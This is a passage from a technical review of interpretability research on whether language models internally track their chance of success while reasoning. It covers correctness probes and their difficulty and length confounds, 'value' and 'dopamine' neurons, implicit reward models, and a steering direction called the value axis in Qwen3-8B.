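If we sample two answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, the probe gives both the same score because it measures only the question's difficulty. Its AUROC on such pairs is therefore 0.50. It is still perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the answers it rates at 0.90 are right, as are 10% of those it rates at 0.10. A low ECE therefore can't rule out that a probe measures only difficulty. A balanced data set such as Afzal and colleagues' can't rule it out either, since half of the answers in this example are right.

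Real data can come close to this. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, drew 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH and probed two 8B models after four tokens of reasoning. The average AUROC was 0.84. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. By the arithmetic above, the easy or hard label alone would give an AUROC of about 0.77 on that model's answers. When David tested the two groups separately, the AUROC fell to 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones, and each group still mixed two levels of difficulty.

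Another problem is that David stopped every answer at 512 tokens, which cut off 566 of the 1,500. An unfinished answer usually counts as wrong, so a probe could do well by predicting which problems need long solutions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) shows how much such limits can matter. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of a model's answers to GSM8K problems counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that a program could read were correct.

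In small models answering factual questions, hidden states add little to predictions of correctness once difficulty is controlled for. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a hidden-state probe with baselines built from the prompt, one of which includes a coarse category of difficulty. The probe improved accuracy at predicting correctness by at most 3 points, which is within the noise. It was clearly better, by 7.4 points, at predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up. This difference makes sense because the model itself produces the refusal, while correctness depends on facts about the world that the model may not have.

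### Two answers to the same question

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question rules out differences in question difficulty as an explanation. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) did this with programs, using unit tests to grade several attempts at each problem. They mainly studied diffusion language models, which revise many positions in a text at once instead of writing from left to right. The AUROC for finished programs was 0.842 in one diffusion model, DiffuCoder-7B, and 0.677 in Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary left-to-right model.

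So those probes detect more than difficulty. They also detect more than style, because they did better than chance on pairs of programs that differed only by a small edit, such as < changed to <=. But the models' own output probabilities were about as informative. A measure of uncertainty in DiffuCoder's token predictions had an AUROC of 0.838. The probability Qwen2.5-Coder gave its own program had an AUROC of 0.703, slightly better than the probe's. The DiffuCoder comparison used only 19 problems, and the researchers picked the best layer on the same data, which favours the probe.

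Kirin applied this comparison to unfinished answers from Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin sampled four answers to each of a set of synthetic logic questions with the options True, False and Unknown.

In earlier versions of Kirin's paper, the probe read everything up to the line marked "FINAL ANSWER". An audit showed that 56% of the readable answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then. For the new test, Kirin cut every answer after 48 tokens and kept only those that had not yet stated a conclusion. The cut also makes every text the same length, so the probe can't use the length of what has been written.

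On 599 questions, a probe on these early hidden states predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. Token confidence, meaning the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it chose, reached 0.515. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and added six facts about each to the baseline, including the length of the prompt, the number of steps in the proof and which option is correct. The results below are for questions that Kirin held out of training. Chance is 0.50 in both columns.

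| What the predictor uses | AUROC across questions | AUROC within a question |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence and facts about the question | 0.681 | 0.52 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.734 | 0.69 |
| The question and the same 48 tokens, read by a fine-tuned text model | 0.701 | 0.72 |

Across questions, the simple facts did as well as the hidden states. Combining them added 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so the gain might be zero. Within questions, the hidden states did much better than the baseline, which had almost no information to use. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of the 73 pairs, with an interval from 64% to 83%. When every answer was scored by a probe that had not been trained on its question, the right answer scored higher in 71% of all 237 pairs in the data.

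The text model in the last row, DeBERTa, was given only the visible words and did about as well as the probe. Even a simple classifier based on word and letter frequencies ranked the right answer first in 75% of the 73 pairs. So the differences between the answers after 48 tokens were mostly visible in the text. *Knowing Before Saying* found that hidden states predicted correctness better than text did, but its text model was BERT, which is weaker than DeBERTa, and its experiment had no pairs of answers to the same question.

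According to *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), a wrong first step lowers the accuracy of the final answer by 40% on average, and by 33% even on easier questions. A probe that detects a bad start is therefore useful for predicting whether the final answer will be correct, but a careful reader could also make a useful prediction from the text.

Kirin also found that the probe's accuracy was related to how early the answers appeared in the text. In 185 of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer appeared earlier than the right one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs and in only 52% of the others, which is close to chance. Ouro may write differently when it is about to answer early, and early answers to these questions tend to be wrong. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, so the finding is tentative.

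Other work confirms that hidden states carry information about timing. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes to predict which tenth of a reasoning trace a token came from. The best was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, though they warn that it may rely on token position and typical lengths. A correctness probe could use the same information whenever wrong answers run long. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that, in one pooled test, two probes meant to locate where reasoning fails did worse than a simple rule based on length in all 20 runs.

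Kirin's result has not yet carried over to other settings. On GSM8K, the probe scored the right answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs, with an interval from 45% to 61%. On another version of Ouro, the figure was 57% of 102 pairs. Both intervals include chance (50%), but neither test rules out a moderate signal.

### The eventual answer and the one about to appear

Some probes predict which answer the model will give, and researchers often take their success as a sign that the model has already settled on an answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a model weighing several candidates names them as it goes. Just before it writes a name, the hidden state has to contain what the network needs to produce that name, so a probe at that point may simply be detecting the next word.

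They tested this on puzzles with several named candidates, using Qwen3.5-4B and only traces that ended correctly. They aligned the traces at the point where the answer first appeared in the conclusion. Sixteen tokens before that point, the probe identified the final answer 18.2% of the time, which is chance level. Its accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after the answer.

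The more telling test used places where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. Han and colleagues trained two probes at the same token, one to predict the next candidate named and the other to predict the final answer. The next-candidate probe was right 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%), and the final-answer probe was right 22.1% of the time (chance was 18.6%). Results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B, at 86.7% and 24.0% respectively.

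To check whether the second probe was too insensitive, the researchers added a trace of the correct candidate to the hidden states at a tenth of full strength. The probe's accuracy rose to 31.7%, so it would probably have detected a natural signal of that strength and form. It could still have missed a weaker signal, or one that the model encodes differently.

Han and colleagues also report a case with the opposite result. They had Qwen3-8B reason about multiple-choice exam questions and used a different kind of probe, which could draw on every earlier position in the reasoning. They again looked at points where the next option mentioned was not the final answer. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next mention beat its baseline by only 23. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the probe for the final answer beat the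 baseline by 40 points.

On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was tracking the model's answer rather than the truth. It is unclear why the two settings differ, because the model, task, probe and positions all changed at once. An attempt to vary them separately failed because some of the probes did not train properly.

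These probes identify an answer, not whether it is correct. A probe can read which answer a model has settled on even when nothing in the model's hidden states marks that answer as right or wrong. A probe can also fail to predict the model's answer from early states that hold information about the correct one. Kirin trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of the logic answers to predict which option the model would choose. On 155 answers that turned out wrong, the probe predicted the option the model went on to choose 17% of the time and the correct option 70% of the time.

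The distinction also affects how to interpret Zhang and colleagues' curve. Their probe improved most in the first and last tenths of a chunk. The late rise would make sense if the probe partly detects the answer that is about to appear, since some answers are more plausible than others for a given problem. The hidden state at the end of a chunk also comes just before the next paragraph, which often begins with a word like "wait", so a probe there might detect that the model is about to question its answer. Zhang and colleagues did not test for either effect.

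### What survives the controls

Comparisons between answers to the same question show that difficulty can't fully explain the predictions, both for finished programs and, in one looped model, for the first 48 tokens of a logic answer. The pruning test by Manvi and colleagues supports this, since their model could pick out better responses to the same prompt from the first 128 tokens, though only after being trained to do so. An AUROC of 0.8 or more across mixed questions is only weak evidence that a model tracks whether its current attempt will succeed.

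The hidden states also probably don't hold much that is missing from the model's output. When researchers compared the probe with a good reader of the text, or with the model's token probabilities, the probe's advantage mostly disappeared. A probe may still take less compute to run than a second model, which matters in practice. But a forecast that any careful reader could make from the text is weak evidence of a private estimate inside the network. To be convincing, a probe would have to beat a strong text reader on more than one task, at telling right from wrong attempts at the same question before any answer appears.

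Xu and colleagues use temporal-difference learning to train a probe that predicts the chance of success directly. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, used rollouts instead. They paused Qwen3 models partway through maths problems, had them write a question about their own reasoning, and predicted from their hidden states the share of rollouts that would end correctly. The Brier score was 0.157 for the smallest model and 0.121 for the largest. These scores are hard to judge without a baseline, because on problems that a model solves 90% of the time, a constant guess of 90% would score 0.09. Combining the hidden states from before and after the question worked better than using either alone, so asking for a question seems to have brought out part of the signal.

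So far, attempts to use the signal to improve answers have mostly failed. When Luo and colleagues intervened on attempts that their probe rated poorly, they spoiled good attempts about as often as they rescued bad ones. Miglani and colleagues steered DiffuCoder towards the hidden states of passing programs, and its success rate fell from 43.3% to 38.8%. Steering in the opposite direction cut it to 29.8%, while random directions left it almost unchanged at 42.9%. The direction therefore affects the model's output in some way, but steering along it can break working programs without fixing faulty ones. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction and found no consistent benefit.

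Because the labels came from known solutions or test suites, these experiments can't separate expected correctness from expected approval.

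## Neurons that track expected success during reasoning

A probe can find information about success in a hidden state, but it doesn't explain why a network would hold that information. One possible reason is that choosing words well is, in theory, linked to value. This link led Xu and colleagues to look for value and TD error in individual neurons.

### Why a good policy might contain a value estimate

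A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation s is the text so far and the action a is the next token. Q(s, a) is the value of the situation the model reaches by adding token a to s.

Suppose that training favours a high final reward but also gives a bonus for keeping the choice of tokens varied, and that a number τ sets the size of the bonus. The best possible policy then satisfies

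log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

where π(a|s) is the probability of token a, and V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ), summed over all tokens. Q and V here include the expected bonus, so they are higher than the plain expected reward, by an amount that shrinks as τ approaches zero.

If τ = 1 and there are only two possible tokens, with Q-values of 2 and 1, then V = log(e² + e¹) = 2.31, and the tokens have probabilities of e^(2 − 2.31) = 0.73 and e^(1 − 2.31) = 0.27. V is the sum of the average Q, 1.73, and the bonus for variety, 0.58. Adding 5 to both Q-values raises V to 7.31 but leaves the differences Q − V, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged.

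The second position is far better than the first, but the probabilities don't show this. Similarly, a model could produce the same output whether its two options for finishing a proof are both good or both hopeless. The probabilities at a single token position only show how the tokens compare with each other, so finding V requires looking inside the network.

The network may not represent V either, because it could learn the differences between Q-values without representing their common level. The identity is therefore a reason to search for a value estimate, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

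### Is there a reward model in every language model?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward model, which people can read from its outputs without further training.

Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. One version searches for the Q-values that make the expert's choices as probable as possible under the soft policy above. Next-token training searches for the logits (the raw scores the network turns into probabilities) that make the training text as probable as possible. These two problems are mathematically the same, so the logits count as valid Q-values.

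Li and colleagues derive a reward for each token from these Q-values and add the rewards up. Over a whole response y to a prompt x, all the V terms cancel except the first:

r(x, y) = α log π(y|x) + V(x)

Here α has the same role as τ. V(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so this reward ranks those responses by the probability the model assigns them.

The theory assumes that the training data come from an expert whose choices are already optimal for the true reward, so probable text is good text only if the people who wrote the data wrote well. Even then, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the expert's behaviour isn't enough to identify the true reward, because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. They do prove a limit on how far the derived preferences between two responses can differ from the true ones. The limit is αHε/2, where H is the length of the response and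 ε is the largest gap between the model's and the expert's log-probabilities at any token. With α = 1, ε = 0.01 and 500 tokens, the limit is 2.5. The difference in preferences can never exceed 1 anyway, so for long answers the limit often guarantees nothing.

Reading V from the logits is also problematic, because next-token training doesn't determine V. Adding 5 to every logit at one position changes V but leaves the probabilities, and so the training loss, unchanged. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) recasts the same kind of inverse reinforcement learning as next-token training plus a penalty based on temporal differences. Ordinary training lacks that penalty, so nothing in it makes the V at one token agree with the V at the next.

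The method still works to a degree. On RM-Bench, which contains pairs of responses in which one is better, the reward derived from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picked the better response 70.2% of the time. The best of the other methods that needed no training reached 64.6%, and the best trained reward model 70.1%. The derived reward did best on chat (84.7%) and safety (91.2%). On maths and code, where quality depends on correctness, it scored 56.7% and 53.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, though the trained reward models weren't much better. Li and colleagues also used the derived reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its average on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. In the example they print, the model before this training starts producing nonsense partway through its answer, so some of the gain may come from tidier answers.

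Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared rewards read from the output with rewards read from the hidden state. They trained two kinds of reward model on the same preference data, starting from the same language models. The explicit kind computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state at the end of the response. The implicit kind uses

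β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π_ref is the model before training and β is a constant. With six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the implicit kind was generally less accurate on responses like those in the training data, and also on paraphrased or translated ones.

Razin and colleagues trace this to implicit reward models' reliance on specific tokens. An implicit reward model can raise a response's reward only by making its tokens more probable, which may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. Explicit reward models generalize better to paraphrases because they use hidden states, which tend to be similar for responses with similar meanings. But implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed to maths or code.

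They also showed that an implicit reward model doesn't have to be able to write good answers in order to recognise them, which rules out one explanation for why it does worse. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, the implicit version told right from wrong cycles 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit version, even though the implicit version couldn't produce a single correct cycle.

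The two papers don't directly contradict each other, since one uses the probabilities of an existing model and the other compares models after preference training. Together they suggest that output probabilities carry some information about an answer's quality, mixed with a lot of information about its wording. The hidden state is a better source of information about quality. In *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025), classifiers on the hidden states of ordinary language models also separated right from wrong answers well.

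### Finding the value neurons

Xu and colleagues mostly studied two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, trained through reinforcement learning with checkable answers. They use "neuron" to mean one number in the hidden state at a given layer, and the names "value neuron" and "dopamine neuron" are analogies with the brain.

Their value probe is a small two-layer network that takes in the hidden state, computes 1,024 intermediate numbers and combines them into one estimate of value. They trained it by temporal-difference (TD) learning, which shrinks the gap, called the TD error, between each estimate and a target. The target is the probe's own estimate one position later or, at the end of the answer, the actual reward of 1 or 0. The discount factor, 0.99999, is close enough to 1 to ignore. Over many rounds of training, information about the outcome spreads back from the end of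 the answer to the prompt.

Researchers can train such a probe more simply when the only reward comes at the end. As *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) points out, they can label every prefix of an answer with the final result and train an ordinary classifier. Given enough data and a flexible enough probe, this yields the same value function. A value probe is therefore closely related to the correctness probes in the previous section and has the same problems.

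Xu and colleagues' new step was to prune the probe's inputs. Each neuron in the hidden state feeds into the probe through 1,024 weights. They ranked the neurons by the sum of those weights' absolute values and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The AUROC stayed roughly level even when only 1% of the neurons were left, about 36 of 3,584 in the 7B model. They found the same pattern in Llama and Phi models, and on programming and instruction-following tasks as well as maths.

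A flat curve means that a few neurons are enough to make the prediction, but the other 99% could still hold the same information. The signal is also fairly weak, and weak signals are easier to compress. The main tests use the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has started its answer, so they can only measure how the model is likely to do on the question. The table gives AUROCs for that position, averaged over four models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. MATH500 contains 500 competition maths problems, and ARC contains multiple-choice science questions.

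| Predictor | MATH500 | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Length of the question | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Linear probe on the whole hidden state | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Probability of the first token | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The number of words in the question predicts success almost as well as the value neurons do on MATH500, and for Qwen3.5-0.8B it does better on both datasets. The value neurons' figures use the best pruning level for each case, which slightly favours them. When Xu and colleagues applied a probe trained on MATH500 to GSM8K, it reached 0.69, compared with 0.66 for question length. Much of this performance may reflect the difficulty of the question, as with other predictions made from the prompt.

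They also read the neurons at the last token of the finished answer, using another set of maths problems. The AUROC was mostly above 0.8 in all four models tested. The model has already written its conclusion by that point, so the probe is assessing an answer rather than forecasting one. Neither test measured the neurons partway through an answer.

The sets of value neurons also overlap before and after reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues compared the base model Qwen-2.5-7B with two versions of it trained by different reinforcement-learning methods. When each set contained 1% of neurons, the overlap between the base model's set and each trained model's set (shared neurons as a fraction of all neurons in either set) was 0.28 and 0.29. About 16 of the 36 neurons in each set were therefore shared, when chance would give fewer than one. If these neurons do carry value, training on rewards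 didn't create them, and the soft-optimal identity can't explain them by itself, because it describes a model already optimised for reward. Base models may pick up the information from text, in which people often comment on how a piece of work is going.

### Zeroing the neurons

The evidence so far supports only the claim that an observer can decode the signal. To test whether the model depends on these neurons, Xu and colleagues set them to zero in the 7B model while it solved problems. Zeroing the top 1% in a single layer cut accuracy on MATH500 from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers. Zeroing the same number of random neurons gave 74.6%. Zeroing the value neurons barely changed accuracy on factual recall questions.

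They then tried parts of the network that earlier research had identified as unusual. Massive activations are a few entries in the hidden state with values far above the rest. Super weights are individual weights with an outsized effect on the output. Rogue dimensions are neurons that dominate measures of similarity between hidden states, and attention sinks are tokens, usually the first, that receive a large share of attention. The results for layer 2 are below.

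| Target of the intervention | MATH500 | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 93.0% | 82.2% |
| Massive activations | 76.0% | 91.6% | 83.0% |
| Super weights | 74.6% | 91.2% | 80.4% |
| Attention sink | 73.2% | 93.0% | 81.6% |
| Rogue dimensions | 65.8% | 81.6% | 79.8% |
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 52.8% | 66.2% |

The model clearly needs something in these neurons to reason, but it is much less clear that it needs a value estimate. A fall of 55 points looks more like general damage, because a model that had lost only its value estimate should still be able to do most of the algebra, though it might miss its mistakes or stop too early.

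One possible cause is the size of the activations. Zeroing a neuron that usually has a large activation changes the hidden state much more than zeroing a typical one, so random neurons are a weak control. Xu and colleagues list overlap with high-activation neurons as an unresolved confound. Zeroing massive activations has little effect, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But zeroing rogue dimensions lowers scores by 9 to 11 points on the two maths sets, so being an outlier does account for some of the damage in this layer. A closer test would compare the value neurons with others of similar typical activation, or set each neuron to its average instead of zero.

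The result for factual recall is weaker evidence than it seems that the damage is specific to reasoning, because facts usually take only a few tokens to state while maths solutions run to hundreds. Suppose the damage gives each token a 0.5% chance of ruining the answer. A 5-token answer would then survive 98% of the time, and a 300-token answer only 22% of the time. Damage that affected every token equally would therefore seem to affect reasoning far more than recall. To rule this out, researchers would need to test a task that has long answers but doesn't depend on judging one's own progress, such as copying or translating a long passage.

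*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) compares zeroing neurons with shifting them towards the values they take for a different property. Zeroing 50 neurons that encoded grammatical gender in Spanish produced errors only 1% of the time. Shifting the same number produced errors 49% of the time, and in 37% of cases the model gave the right word with the wrong gender. These gender errors are good evidence because they change the gender and leave the rest of the word intact.

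An equivalent test here would take a model that is doing well and shift its value neurons towards the activations they have in failing attempts. If these neurons work as a value estimate, the model should start to doubt and recheck sound work without losing its ability to calculate. Xu and colleagues list such targeted steering as a next step. They call their interventions preliminary and note doubts about how stable the probe is across rollouts. In discussing these limits, they credit an independent, pre-registered replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the results.

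### Dopamine neurons and changes in value

Dopamine neurons in animals respond to the difference between expected and actual reward. Xu and colleagues looked for neurons in a language model that do something similar between one paragraph of reasoning and the next. This bears more directly on unfinished answers than the value tests do, because it looks for a change that happens while the model is working.

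They estimated each paragraph's TD error from rollouts, as described earlier, and trained a second small probe to predict it from the hidden state averaged over the paragraph's tokens. When they pruned this probe in the same way, its predictions again remained accurate with few neurons left.

Predicted and estimated TD errors agree only modestly. For the 7B model on MATH500, their rank correlation averaged 0.281 across layers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. This figure covers only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points (a TD error larger than 0.3 in either direction). When the threshold was lowered to 0.1, which includes many smaller changes, the correlation was 0.152. Part of the gap may be noise in the rollout estimates, which matters more when the true change is small. Still, the probe seems to detect breakthroughs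 and serious mistakes better than ordinary progress.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the pattern with neuron 1517 in layer 5. In one solution, the model began with a low estimated chance of success, and the neuron's activity rose sharply around the 200th token, when the model reached a key conclusion. In another, the model started well, and the activity dropped when the model made an error between the 300th and 400th tokens. The neuron ranked among the top 50 in its layer on two sets of maths problems. But Xu and colleagues chose these two solutions as examples, and with thousands of neurons in each layer, some will follow almost any curve for a few hundred tokens.

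The way the researchers prepared the data also weakens the case that these neurons forecast success. Before averaging, they rescaled each neuron's activations by their mean and spread over the whole response, including tokens after the paragraph being measured. A reading at paragraph three therefore depends slightly on paragraph ten. If failing answers end in long, confused passages, those passages could affect the earlier readings.

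One experiment tested whether the two sets of neurons are connected. Zeroing the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers of the 14B model moved the peaks and troughs in neuron 1517's activation, while zeroing a random 20% of neurons left the curve mostly unchanged. But zeroing just 1% of the value neurons can do a lot of damage, so a change in one later neuron after zeroing 20% is hard to interpret.

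### Using the dopamine probe to guide a search

The best evidence for the dopamine probe comes from using it to choose between continuations. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four candidates, the probe scored them, and the model continued from the highest-scoring one. All four candidates continue the same text, so the difficulty of the question can't explain why one scores higher than another.

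The table shows accuracy on MATH500 for two of the models, and the average over all three that Xu and colleagues tested.

| Way of choosing | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average of three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.8% | 46.3% | 66.1% |
| Gain in probability from reinforcement learning | 74.8% | 45.8% | 63.5% |
| Average token probability | 78.7% | 41.7% | 64.2% |
| P(True) | 76.0% | 47.2% | 67.3% |
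| Most common final answer | 76.0% | 54.2% | 65.0% |
| Dopamine probe | 82.7% | 54.6% | 72.3% |

The probe beat random choice by 6.2 points on average. The margin was only 2.3 points on the third model, and a simple vote among finished answers did nearly as well as the probe on Llama. A probe trained on Llama's MATH500 solutions also helped on GSM8K, raising accuracy from 90.7% with random choice to 94.4%.

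The second row of the table shows a test of the identity from the start of this section. When reinforcement learning also penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, the identity holds for the ratio π/π_ref, which implicit reward models use. In theory, the tokens whose probability rose most during training should mark the good steps. On this task, choosing steps this way did slightly worse than choosing at random, while the hidden-state probe did better. Real training falls well short of the ideal that the identity describes.

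The comparison isn't quite fair, because the dopamine probe was the only method in the table trained on rollouts to recognize good paragraphs. A fair comparison would be with a text model trained on the same labels. In the previous section, a good reader of the text often matched the probes, and one could do so here too, since the probe scores paragraphs the model has already written. Xu and colleagues also used the layer that worked best. Even so, the search is better evidence of a progress signal than the value neurons are, because it compares steps within one attempt and choosing steps this way improves the final result.

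Every reward in these experiments came from checking whether the answer was correct. Xu and colleagues haven't tested open-ended writing, where people or other models have to judge quality, so the experiments don't show whether the neurons would track correctness or approval if the two differed.

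## A direction for being on the right track in Qwen3-8B

Pushing a model both ways along a single direction is a gentler test than zeroing neurons. Jiang and colleagues did this in Qwen3-8B with a direction they call the value axis, which is meant to show how likely the model's current strategy is to achieve its goals.

### The guessing game

To build the axis, the researchers needed text in which the chance of success changes at a known point, so they invented a game. The player must rewrite a Wikipedia paragraph to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as containing a dash or naming a musical instrument. The user replies only +1 or −1. After five failed attempts, the game moves on to another paragraph, but the criterion stays the same.

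Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 conversations in Qwen's style, using 50 criteria, so Qwen did not play the game itself. In each conversation, the player follows wrong guesses until it finds the criterion in a randomly chosen paragraph between the second and the sixth. From then on, it states the criterion correctly and succeeds at the first attempt. The researchers then recorded Qwen's hidden states on these conversations.

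The axis comes from the first paragraph after the discovery. Suppose the criterion is to include a dash, and the player writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The researchers average the hidden states over the tokens after the dash and subtract the average over the tokens before it:

v = average over conversations of (mean h after − mean h before)

To score a new text, they compute the cosine similarity between v and the hidden state at each token, then average the results. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers point the same way.

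The user has not yet replied to this paragraph, so Qwen can only anticipate the +1. The chance of success may not jump at the dash, though. The player has just written that the criterion is to include a dash, and a reader who believes this would already expect a +1 before the dash appears. The chance might rise only from 0.9 to 1. But the dash does make the paragraph meet the requirement, so the axis may partly represent having done what the user asked rather than being likely to do it.

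### Better, or just later?

The first test used 25 new criteria. The task was again to tell tokens after the decisive one from tokens before it, and the axis had an AUROC above 0.95 at layers 21 and 22. Jiang and colleagues used layer 21 for most of their other experiments.

The "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, both in the construction and in this test, so a direction that encoded only how far through the paragraph each token is would also score well. If all paragraphs were equally long and the decisive token were equally likely to fall anywhere in them, ranking single tokens by position would give an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83. Averaging the tokens on each side before ranking would give 1.00, because the average position of the "before" tokens is always in the first half of the paragraph and that of the "after" tokens is always in the second. So an AUROC of 0.95 is not good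 evidence that the axis measures value.

Jiang and colleagues report no control for position in the main text or appendices. They could easily add one by splitting paragraphs that earned −1 at matching points, computing the same difference and subtracting it. Two of the three researchers, Kauvar and Lindsey, had worked on a related method a few months earlier in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). That team used short stories to build directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then found the main ways in which hidden states vary across emotionally neutral transcripts and removed these from each direction. A similar step might have removed some of the effect of position, since token position varies in neutral text too.

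The words linked to the axis don't make clear what it represents. Multiplying a direction by the network's output matrix, a technique called the logit lens, shows which tokens the direction makes more likely. Jiang and colleagues say that the top 30 include many tokens of "positive encouragement", such as the Chinese for "figure out a way", "go further" and "bonus points". But the first two on the list mean "other issues" and "omission". Several others, including "again" (twice), "next time", "afterward" and the German for "also", would suit a direction for text that continues from something earlier.

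Position can't explain everything, however, because several later tests compare texts at about the same position.

### Confidence, backtracking and corrupted code

The researchers had Qwen attempt 455 problems from the AIME maths contest, then asked whether it thought its answer was correct. They sampled 100 replies to this question for each problem and took the share of "yes" as the model's confidence. The average score over the last ten tokens before the reply separated problems where confidence was above 50% from the rest, with an AUROC above 0.75.

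When the researchers supplied the reply, the score was higher on "yes" than on "no". Asking whether the answer was *incorrect* reversed this, so the axis isn't simply a direction for agreeing. But these readings come after the request for a judgement, which may have prompted the assessment. They also concern what Qwen says about its answers, and Jiang and colleagues give no figure for how well the axis separates right AIME answers from wrong ones.

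A second comparison used scores taken while Qwen was writing its solutions. Of 4,550 solutions, 1,584 contained at least one phrase such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "Actually". These scored lower on average than the others in 500-token stretches at the same distance from the start. Position can't explain the difference here, but difficulty could, since hard problems probably cause more backtracking. The researchers had ten solutions to each problem, so they could have compared solutions with and without backtracking on the same problem, but they report only the overall averages.

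The score also dropped sharply just before a backtracking phrase. This is consistent with the model changing course when its prospects look poor, but it would also occur if the hidden state only encoded the upcoming word "Wait". *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* raises this objection to probes for a model's final answer.

The test on code comes closest to measuring success itself. The researchers took 225 programming problems with correct solutions and made four altered versions of each solution by inserting bugs, breaking the syntax, shuffling the lines, or replacing the variable names with single letters. The originals scored higher on average than each kind of altered version. Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group, was 1.05 for shuffled lines and 0.69 for single-letter names. Versions with bugs or syntax errors were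 harder to tell from the originals.

If the axis measured expected success, the programs with renamed variables should have scored about the same as the originals, since they still work, and the ones with bugs much lower. Qwen may not have detected the bugs, many of which are small changes, but that doesn't explain why working code scores lower when its names are short. The axis may respond to how clear or familiar the code looks. It may also respond to how a person would rate the code, since readers tend to dislike single-letter names.

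### Pushing the model up and down

Steering along the axis changed the model's behaviour in the expected ways. The researchers gave Qwen 400 partial AIME solutions and asked whether each was likely to reach the correct answer. Qwen said "yes" more often when steered towards high value and less often when steered towards low value, and the effect reversed when they asked whether the answer would be incorrect. When Qwen solved the problems itself, it backtracked less when steered towards high value and more when steered towards low value.

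On the programming problems, pushing upwards gave shorter programs with fewer comments and fewer type hints (notes about what kind of data each variable holds). Pushing downwards gave longer programs with rambling comments. Directions from several nearby layers had similar effects.

So the second of the three claims, that the model uses the signal, has better support here than in the neuron experiments. General damage could hardly make the model more hesitant when it is steered one way along the axis and less hesitant when it is steered the other way. But Jiang and colleagues don't compare the axis with random directions of the same strength, and the steering results don't show which of the features mixed into the axis causes the effect.

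They also don't report whether steering made the answers more or less accurate. Their printed example suggests that steering can change the model's confidence without changing its accuracy. The task is to decide whether one string can become another by repeatedly sorting parts of it into ascending order. Qwen wrote one program with a push downwards, one with no steering and one with a push upwards. The first has a ten-line comment, and the last has no comments or type hints but uses the same method as the unsteered one. All three are wrong. Sorting "ba" gives "ab", but each program would report that "ba" can't become "ab".

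### Training a preference for one word

The researchers next tested whether training can change what scores highly. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. They trained 50 versions of Qwen, each to pick a particular item, such as "accordion", from a short list. On average, the versions chose their item 88% of the time, up from 27% before training.

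To measure the effect on the axis, the researchers inserted each item on the list as the model's answer and compared the scores on each item's tokens. The preferred word scored highest in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36.2% after training. This share rose for 44 of the 50 words. Ten other versions of the model learned to avoid a word, and the share of trials in which that word scored lowest rose from 21.9% to 27.3%.

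The change also appeared in ordinary sentences. When the researchers inserted sentences containing a preferred word as the model's own text, the score on that word had risen about 25 times as much as the score on words without preference training. A ratio like this can look dramatic when the scores on the control words barely change.

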